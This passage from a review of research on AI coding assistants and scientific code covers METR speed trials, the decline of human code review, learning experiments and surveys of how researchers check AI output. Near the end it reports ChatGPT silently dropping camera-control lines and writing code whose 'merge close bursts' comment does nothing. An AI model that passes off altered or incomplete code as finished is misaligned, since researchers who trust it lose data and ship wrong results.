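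Sandoval and colleagues graded the code by hand because they found that security scanners missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms. Mousavi and colleagues did the same after a well-regarded tool failed to detect the relevant flaws in one of their tasks. Their two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but they could work from a fixed list of mistakes. Reviewers grading scientists' analyses by hand would first have to agree on what the right analysis was.

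Scientists may have one advantage over the developers in these experiments, many of whom knew little about security. Scientists usually know their own data, so they may notice a wrong number of patients if the script prints it. But a faulty analysis gives a wrong result the first time it runs, whereas a security flaw usually harms nobody until an attacker finds it.

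## Controlled experiments on speed and self-assessment

The developers in the security experiments misjudged code they had written for small tasks that researchers set them. They might have judged better in a project they knew well. METR ran a trial with developers working on familiar projects. It measured how long the work took rather than whether the code was right, but the developers also estimated how AI had affected their speed, so the researchers could compare those estimates with the measured times.

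For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

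The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Beforehand, they forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the study, the developers still estimated that AI had saved them 20%. The researchers also asked outside experts, and the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted average time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

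### Where the time went

The developers logged the minutes they spent on a task before submitting a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and on any changes the reviewer then asked for, but not time spent waiting for the review. They also usually recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own logs, so careless timekeeping does not explain the result. A simple comparison of averages would have given a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

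Becker and colleagues labelled the developers' activity in 74 of the recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it (4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they received in Cursor. One reported losing at least an hour on a task before they discarded the AI's changes and started again without it. Three quarters said they read every line of the AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

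The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. Four of the five were that the AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complicated, the developers already knew the projects very well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read it. One developer explained that the AI had no way to determine that it needed to keep a particular line for compatibility with older data. The slowdown was also larger on the kinds of tasks a developer had done many times before.

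The fifth explanation is the developers' optimism. They didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Some may have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But a preference for easier work would not explain why they thought they had been faster.

The researchers found evidence against several explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. They could not determine whether more practice would have helped. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, but the one developer who reported more experience than that worked faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said that he had misreported his experience and had also used Cursor for more than 50 hours. Including his tasks, on which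 AI had slowed him down, reduced the group's estimated speed-up from about 25% to about zero.

The result comes from sixteen people working on code they knew unusually well, a special case, so it is not a general estimate of how AI affects programming speed. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a trial at Google, AI made 96 engineers an estimated 21% faster on one assigned task, though with a wide confidence interval.

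### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers had started to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for those ten, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

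The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up.

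METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

Some of this selection was probably present from the start. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole, even for early 2025.

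The slowdown result is now out of date. METR considers it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and its later studies measure how large the gains are. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them all the same task, which was to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it does not show how either model compares with working without AI.

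People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are much higher than anything the experiments have measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour may have saved two days of work on a display that was never worth that much time.

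Some respondents also appear to have exaggerated. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

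### From misjudged speed to misjudged correctness

Becker and colleagues found that experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their speed by almost 40 percentage points. The study did not measure correctness, and its data give some reasons to doubt that scientists are equally wrong about whether AI-written code is correct.

The developers' logs of how long they had worked agreed with the recordings, so their mistake was in estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who uses AI and believes it saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. Because developers don't do the same task both ways, they never see the comparison that would correct this belief. By contrast, they can check whether a program is correct by reading, running and testing it.

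These developers misjudged their speed but seem to have been strict about quality. They rejected most of what the AI offered. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes when AI had been allowed and 9 when it had not, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of pull requests. This is only indirect evidence of quality, since a reviewer can miss the same mistake as the developer. People who have known a project for five years also have an advantage that a scientist with a new script lacks.

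A better argument for a connection is that judgements of speed and correctness may both depend on how easy the work felt. One developer in METR's trial said using AI felt like less effort, and another "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using it. Somebody who takes ease as a sign of speed might also take it as a sign that the code is right. That would fit the Stanford experiment, in which people with AI wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. But other developers in METR's trial noticed no difference in effort, and nobody tested whether those who found the work easier overestimated their speed the most.

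The trial is more relevant to claims that compare work done with and without AI than to claims that a script is correct, which a scientist can support with a test. A scientist who says "our analyses are as reliable as they were before we used AI" is comparing them with analyses that nobody carried out, and the developers got this kind of judgement wrong. It is probably harder for the scientist, because the developers at least knew how long they had worked, while a laboratory usually doesn't know how many errors its analyses contain. Such assurances deserve little weight unless the laboratory has measured its error rate.

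Although the developers were wrong about AI's average effect, their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would be more useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. If the same is true of correctness, scientists could use their own judgement to decide which scripts to check first, but not how much checking is enough.

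An experiment could test the connection directly by having people complete tasks with AI, estimate the time saved, and then judge how likely each of several AI-written programs, some with known faults, is to be correct. If the people who most overestimate the time saved are also the most overconfident about the faulty programs, METR's result would be some evidence about verification in general. Without such evidence, the result is only a reason to measure how well people judge correctness.

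### Whether review keeps up with the code

Most developers in the 2025 trial said they read all the AI code they used, which was feasible when they were doing one two-hour task at a time. Reading it all is harder when AI writes nearly everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests merged into the company's code per engineer.

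The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. AI use was not randomly assigned. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The gain was small and not statistically significant in code from before 2022, which fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, old projects.

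Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

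These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310, of which roughly 99 have none. The number of pull requests without human review has therefore grown about ninefold, and the amount of code in them has grown more because each change is larger.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows that review also declined beyond this company, in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, but they commented less per line. Some of the code in that second group may also have come from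 AI without leaving a trace.

Despite all this, He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share of a developer's own pull requests that were reverts also did not increase after the developer started using AI. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. If the AI had been adding many obvious faults to the company's product, reverts and bug fixes would probably have been more common.

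A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. The number of reverts therefore depends on both the number of faults and the share of them that people find. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and people notice and revert half of them. That makes 20 reverts and leaves 20 faulty changes in the code. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 but people catch and revert only a quarter, there are still 20 reverts, but 60 faulty changes remain. There is no evidence that this happened at the company, but with fewer people reading the code it is a real possibility, and a count of reverts could not rule it out.

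He and colleagues accept that counting reverts and quick bug fixes misses many defects, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The AI reviewers may have caught some of the defects that people no longer looked for. How much they caught depends on whether they make different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only just begun to evaluate such reviewers.

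A low number of reverts would be even less reassuring for research code. When a change breaks a feature that a company's customers use, they complain, and an engineer has a reason to check it. The script that counted every patient four times causes no visible failure and gives the researcher a publishable result, so nobody would think to revert it.

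## Controlled experiments on learning to program with AI help

Reviewers can only catch faults they know how to recognise. Programmers have mostly learned to do this by writing code, watching it fail and working out why. If an AI writes the code and it runs the first time, a beginner gets much less of this practice. Researchers have tested whether people learn less as a result, usually by letting some learners use AI and then testing everyone without it.

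### The Trio experiment

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers all used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. The researchers randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant. Both researchers worked at or with Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no obvious commercial interest in an unfavourable result.

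The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and, if asked, write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

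The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The control group's average may have been nearer 65%, because the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.738 (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77% of the control group. But with only 52 people the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.2 to 1.3.

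The AI group saved very little time in return for this loss. They finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But the time limit probably hid part of the saving, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did.

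Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group's average was lower at every level of experience. The result therefore seems to apply to anyone, not just beginners, who is learning an unfamiliar tool, as scientists often do.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they used the assistant. The table covers 24 of the 26 people.

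| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
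| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or stuck to conceptual questions averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged about 33%.

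This does not show that asking for explanations preserved their learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this style of programming could get by with asking only about concepts, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The researchers also labelled the patterns high-scoring or low-scoring according to their results, so a gap between the two sets was inevitable. And an average of two people can change a lot if one of them scores unusually low. Anthropic states in its summary that the analysis does not draw a causal link.

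People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into understanding the code.

### Learning from mistakes

The gap between the AI and control groups was largest on debugging questions, which involved finding faults in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

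Their explanation is that people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had used AI. Fixing some of these errors meant learning material that was on the quiz. For example, a Trio programmer has to write "await" before calling certain functions. If they forget, the function doesn't run and Python prints a warning, so they have to find out what "await" does.

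This explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the number of errors to test it. The AI group may also have learned less because they read less. One participant in that group admitted to getting lazy and not reading the introduction to Trio closely. The two people with the highest average score had let the AI write their code and then asked it questions about the code, so people can probably learn without fixing their own mistakes.

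Shen and Tamkin chose the question types with AI supervision in mind. To check a script, a person has to work out what it does, recognise any error and find the cause. In the earlier patient example, someone who reads code well would see that the join could duplicate patients. Someone good at debugging who saw 800 rows instead of 200 would trace the extra rows to the join. A researcher who lacks both skills can do little except ask the AI whether its own script is right.

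But the quiz may overstate how well practice with Trio prepares people to check research code. People answering a debugging question know to look for a fault, and the errors the control group learned from tended to produce messages. When code fails silently, nothing prompts people to look for a fault. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people found more of the planted errors in code they had written themselves, is closer to real checking.

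### Results with programming students

Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after a single session, so their result does not show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) includes a later test. Straight after programming, 26 students who had worked without AI scored 53% on a quiz about the content of their work, compared with 41% for 29 who had used ChatGPT. The gap was the same 48 hours later. By then, 12 of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line of their own code, compared with one of the other students. However, the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may partly explain why they remembered more.

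Another limit of the Trio experiment is that participants used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expected a coding agent to harm learning more, because it needs less from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only general snippets of up to five lines. The students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, then answered questions about their own program, mostly without seeing it.

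The agent users produced better programs in less time but scored much lower on the questions (*d* above 0.8). Next, the students had to add features to their programs without the agent. The agent users did slightly better on average because they started with better code. But among students whose first versions had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Reviewing the agent's work did not make up for this. Seven students who approved its changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. The reviewers still scored below the average for chatbot users, and they had started out knowing more about web programming. This experiment compared an agent with a deliberately restricted chatbot, and it tested whether students understood one program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. Still,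 it gives scientists reason to doubt that they can let an agent write their code and learn by reading it.

People in both experiments seem to have had some idea of what they missed. The AI group in the Trio experiment reported learning less than the control group, and the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment reported understanding their code less well. This is more encouraging than the overconfidence in the security experiments. But most of the agent users preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

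Other experiments found no loss of learning. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes a trial in which 275 students did a programming exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but all three groups learned about the same amount. In their review of similar trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes note that the Munich researchers originally assigned 452 students and excluded many from the analysis. These exclusions make the comparison less reliable.

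*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) describes an experiment in which students spent 45 minutes learning basic Python. Contractor and Reyes calculate that students who had practised with ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test without it in this experiment, and 0.42 higher in a second experiment by the same team. Neither difference was statistically significant. They also review a ten-session trial with 69 children and teenagers. Those who had used AI did about as well as the others on an immediate test, and perhaps slightly better at modifying code a week later.

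In their own experiment, which did not involve programming, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules of the first test reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Across the 14 earlier trials in the review, which covered subjects from medicine to languages, the average gain from AI was 0.19.

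AI help does not always reduce learning, and the loss in the Trio experiment is unusually large. The conditions may explain part of it. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, whereas Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct test answers. One Trio participant wrote that the time limit had left less time than usual to understand the library. If time pressure is the reason, a scientist with a deadline next week may learn much less from the same assistant than one who has set aside a month to learn a method.

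### Answers, hints and giving up

The best-known evidence on what kind of AI help people should get comes from school mathematics. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, Turkish high-school students practised with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or, in the control group, without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Those who got hints did about as well on the exam as the control group.

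The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the loss in the Trio experiment. The two percentages are similar but hard to compare, because the exam's 17% is a share of the control group's score and the Trio figure is a difference in points on the quiz.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered randomly chosen learners towards more active use of the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. This is better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn than the patterns in the Trio experiment. But the evidence is weaker for programming, because the Munich trial was one of the two exceptions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that such trials assign people a tool and cannot directly assign them a way of thinking.

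According to *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), brief instruction in an introductory programming course led students to write prompts more suited to learning. In a trial with 7,200 students, AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses improved results in supervised exams (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026). Most scientists who teach themselves a new package have no instructor to provide such training or tools.

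AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

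In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before anyone had access to AI, and the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference was not significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found clearer differences in both solving and skipping.

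Most AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and they did worst once the assistant was gone. Those who had mainly asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Again, participants had chosen how to use the assistant. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping a problem, whereas a scientist has good reasons to persist. Persistence probably matters for checking code too, but nobody in these experiments had to check any, so it is only a guess that people who get used to instant answers would check less.

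### A doctoral student learns a statistics package

Suppose a doctoral student in public health needs a mixed model, a kind of regression for data with several measurements per person. The student has never used the package that fits these models and asks an assistant to write the code. There are 200 patients with blood-pressure readings from four visits each, so the table should have 800 rows. The code also has to specify which readings belong to the same patient, but the assistant groups them by visit instead. The model runs without an error message, treats each patient's readings as if they came from different people, and makes the evidence for the treatment look stronger than it is.

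The experiments support the first part of this story. People who finish a task with unfamiliar code written by an AI can end up knowing less about that code than people who wrote their own, especially if they were in a hurry and didn't ask for explanations. The student's supervisor might not notice, because it's hard to tell from good code how much the person who submitted it knows. When students used the agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, those who knew little about web programming submitted programs as accurate as those from students who knew a lot.

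None of these experiments taught a statistics package, so it is an inference that the same would happen with one. The student also has years to learn the package and a thesis to defend, unlike a participant paid to spend 35 minutes on Trio. With that time, the student might catch up, or the gap might grow with every script the AI writes. The long-term evidence is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest website from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested AI use were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those connected to elite international contests.

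We are also inferring that this gap in knowledge would keep the student from noticing the wrong grouping. Someone who doesn't know what the grouping term does would struggle to see that it is wrong. But a student who wrote the model by hand could make the same mistake and would get no error message to learn from. Knowing more may not lead to more checking either, since surveys suggest that researchers' checks vary little with programming experience.

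Even if both inferences are right, the student's published results may be no worse, because better code can make up for weaker checks, as the earlier formula showed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 1,000 scripts the student writes by hand are wrong, and that the student catches half of these. Of the 900 scripts that pass, 100 are wrong, or 11%. If the assistant gets only 50 of 1,000 wrong and the student, having learned less, catches just 15 of them, then 35 of the 985 that pass are wrong, or 3.6%. If the assistant were wrong as often as the student, the weaker checks would make the results worse. Even a very good assistant cannot make up for the student's lost skill at catching mistakes that depend on something only the student knows, such as that two patient numbers in the table belong to the same person.

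## Surveys, interviews and logs: how researchers say they check AI-written code

The student with the mixed model could still catch the wrong grouping by checking the results carefully. Most of the evidence on whether researchers do this in their own work comes from three linked studies led by Gabrielle O'Brien at the University of Michigan. In May 2024, O'Brien surveyed 199 researchers, interviewed 14 of them and read some of their chat logs. A larger survey reached 868 scientists in July and August 2025, and a later analysis covers what many of them wrote about one occasion when they used AI. All three studies recruited heavily at Michigan, and the later analysis drew on the 2025 survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

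### Mostly chatbots, often in unfamiliar languages

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists, 843 of whom worked in the United States. Graduate students were the largest group. Asked how often they programmed with AI, respondents most commonly answered "sometimes". The number who used it most of the time or always was about the same as the number who had never tried it or had stopped using it. Students used it the most.

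Of the 609 people who named a main tool, 64% named ChatGPT. In all, 77.5% named a general chat tool, and 14.4% named a tool made for programmers, such as GitHub Copilot. Only nine people named Claude Code, a coding agent. Cost alone doesn't explain the preference for chat, since only 29% of the researchers in the 2024 survey had tried an autocomplete tool, although their university gave all of them free access to Copilot.

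The interviews suggest that many scientists turn to AI when they must use a programming language they don't know well. Some had joined a laboratory that used a different language from theirs, and one worked almost entirely in R but had inherited Python code from a previous assistant. They asked the AI about things they would once have looked up in the documentation.

### The checks people report

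In the 2025 survey, people who used AI described one real task, how they had used the tool for it and how they had decided its output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues analysed these accounts in their 2026 paper. Of 527 accounts, 21 were too vague to classify. The table shows how many of the other 506 mentioned each check. An account could mention more than one.

| Check | Accounts | Share |
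|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a benchmark result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 10 | 2.0% |
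| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI | 2 | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts described only one check. The "ran the code" category includes people who wrote that they had "tested" it, unless they clearly meant automated tests. One respondent said they read less of the code and relied more on running it as a project became more complicated, when reading would probably be most useful.

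These figures include only the checks people thought worth mentioning, so they may undercount. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the result with what they expected. But people may have exaggerated their diligence because researchers were asking about it. A single account is also weak evidence of a person's general habits. In the same group, 28.7% said they used unit tests about half the time or more, roughly ten times the share who mentioned a test suite. Some may have left their tests out of the account, and others may not have thought a small request to ChatGPT needed testing.

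O'Brien and colleagues argue that a check should be judged less by whether it is formal than by whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. References, benchmark results, colleagues and hand calculations all provide such evidence. At most 99 of the 506 accounts, or about a fifth, mentioned any of these, assuming no account mentioned more than one.

The researchers don't count inspecting the output as outside evidence, which seems too strict. A scientist who notices 800 rows in the output when the study has 200 patients is using knowledge that didn't come from the AI. Some respondents did check for something specific, such as whether a matrix that should be symmetric was symmetric, or whether the data covered the right dates. Others wrote only that they had eyeballed the result. The table lists both as inspecting the output, although the specific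 checks could catch many more errors.

### Why plots are easier to check than data handling

Preparing data was the most common task (121 accounts), followed by making plots (100). In 56 of the plotting accounts, people judged the result by looking at the plot. One wrote that the result was "literally visually validated", and another said they would probably accept such code immediately.

Checking the code by looking at the plot is often reasonable, because many of these people wanted the AI to change a colour, a font or the thickness of a line, and anyone can see whether it did. A plot is weaker evidence that the code is correct when the AI also selected or grouped the data before drawing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI tools could display those steps alongside the plot.

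Data-handling code can produce a result that looks right but is wrong. People asked the AI to merge tables, filter rows, convert dates and fill in missing values. One person asked for a "somewhat complicated join", the operation that turned 200 patients into 800 rows in the earlier example. Of the 121 data-handling accounts, 26 mentioned no check except running the code, which would have missed the extra rows.

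Some people did much better. One made two small files of invented data with an easily calculated right answer and ran the code on them. This could have exposed the duplicated patients, but only if the person had remembered that the real laboratory file had several rows for the same patient and had made the invented one the same way.

Running the code was the only check in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, but in only 7 of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing and 7 of 55 of statistical analysis. So researchers seem to adapt their checks to the task. Running debugged code shows whether the error message has gone, but not whether the AI changed something else to get rid of it.

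The respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the AI's output from 1 to 5. The average was higher for people who described plotting tasks (4.32, against 4.07 for everyone else) and lower for those who described debugging (3.86, against 4.19). People therefore had some sense of which results are easy to judge, but their confidence was not detectably lower for data handling, where mistakes can be much harder to see.

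### What analysts do when somebody watches

Written accounts leave out much of what people do. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) instead watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early system that wrote and ran its own code. The participants saw the question, the AI's explanation and code, and the data at each stage. They thought aloud as they checked a total of 52 analyses, 39 of which contained errors.

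In 41 of the 52 cases, they began by following what the AI had done. They looked at the data next on 17 of the 31 occasions when they had noticed a possible problem but weren't yet sure it was an error. For example, one person suspected that a list of the top Nivea products left out the brand "Nivea Men", and filtered the original table to check.

General knowledge also helped participants spot suspicious results. One noticed that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another thought that 2,800 flights in a day was a lot and went back to examine the AI's method.

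Quick checks could also mislead. One participant wanted to see whether the percentages in a table added up to 100, and would have felt confident if they did. But the AI had calculated them along the rows instead of down the columns, or the reverse, so anyone who added them up in the direction the AI had used would have got 100 and missed the mistake.

Participants with more experience were more likely to begin with a plan, such as a list of likely errors or an expectation about the result. But in the 2026 analysis by O'Brien and colleagues, experience was almost unrelated to the number of checks people reported (r = −.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Both findings could be true, because an experienced scientist and a beginner may both write that they inspected the output when only the experienced one knew what to look for.

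These participants were probably more careful than people at work usually are, because the researchers had warned them that the analyses might be wrong and started everyone with a practice example that contained an error. But they were also working with other people's data and could not ask the AI questions. Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check, so their study gives no error-detection rate to apply to scientists. The tasks involved rearranging and summarising data, but not fitting statistical models.

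### Changes that researchers missed

For the 2024 study, ten of the 14 interviewees gave O'Brien logs of their chatbot conversations, and another demonstrated Copilot on a shared screen. O'Brien found three cases in which the interviewee had not noticed what the AI had done, although the study was not designed to find mistakes.

One researcher asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a scientific paper into code. The program had to smooth a signal over a window of a specified length and remove duplicate events that occurred close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines that ran, but the smoothing window was twice the specified length, and the part with the comment "merge close bursts" did not remove any duplicates. The researcher accepted the code and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked.

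Another researcher had inherited a script for an online experiment, with two versions of a check that participants were paying attention. She asked ChatGPT which one to use, and it recommended one for its style and error handling. But the versions treated participants differently. One told those who failed the check to turn up the volume and try again. The other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts before the experiment continued. The choice could affect the data, so it was a scientific decision, but ChatGPT had presented it as a question of good programming.

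In the last case, a researcher gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The new version lacked the lines that turned the cameras on, and the researcher found the next day that no data had come in overnight. ChatGPT appears to have removed lines from this researcher's code before, based on other logs from around that time.

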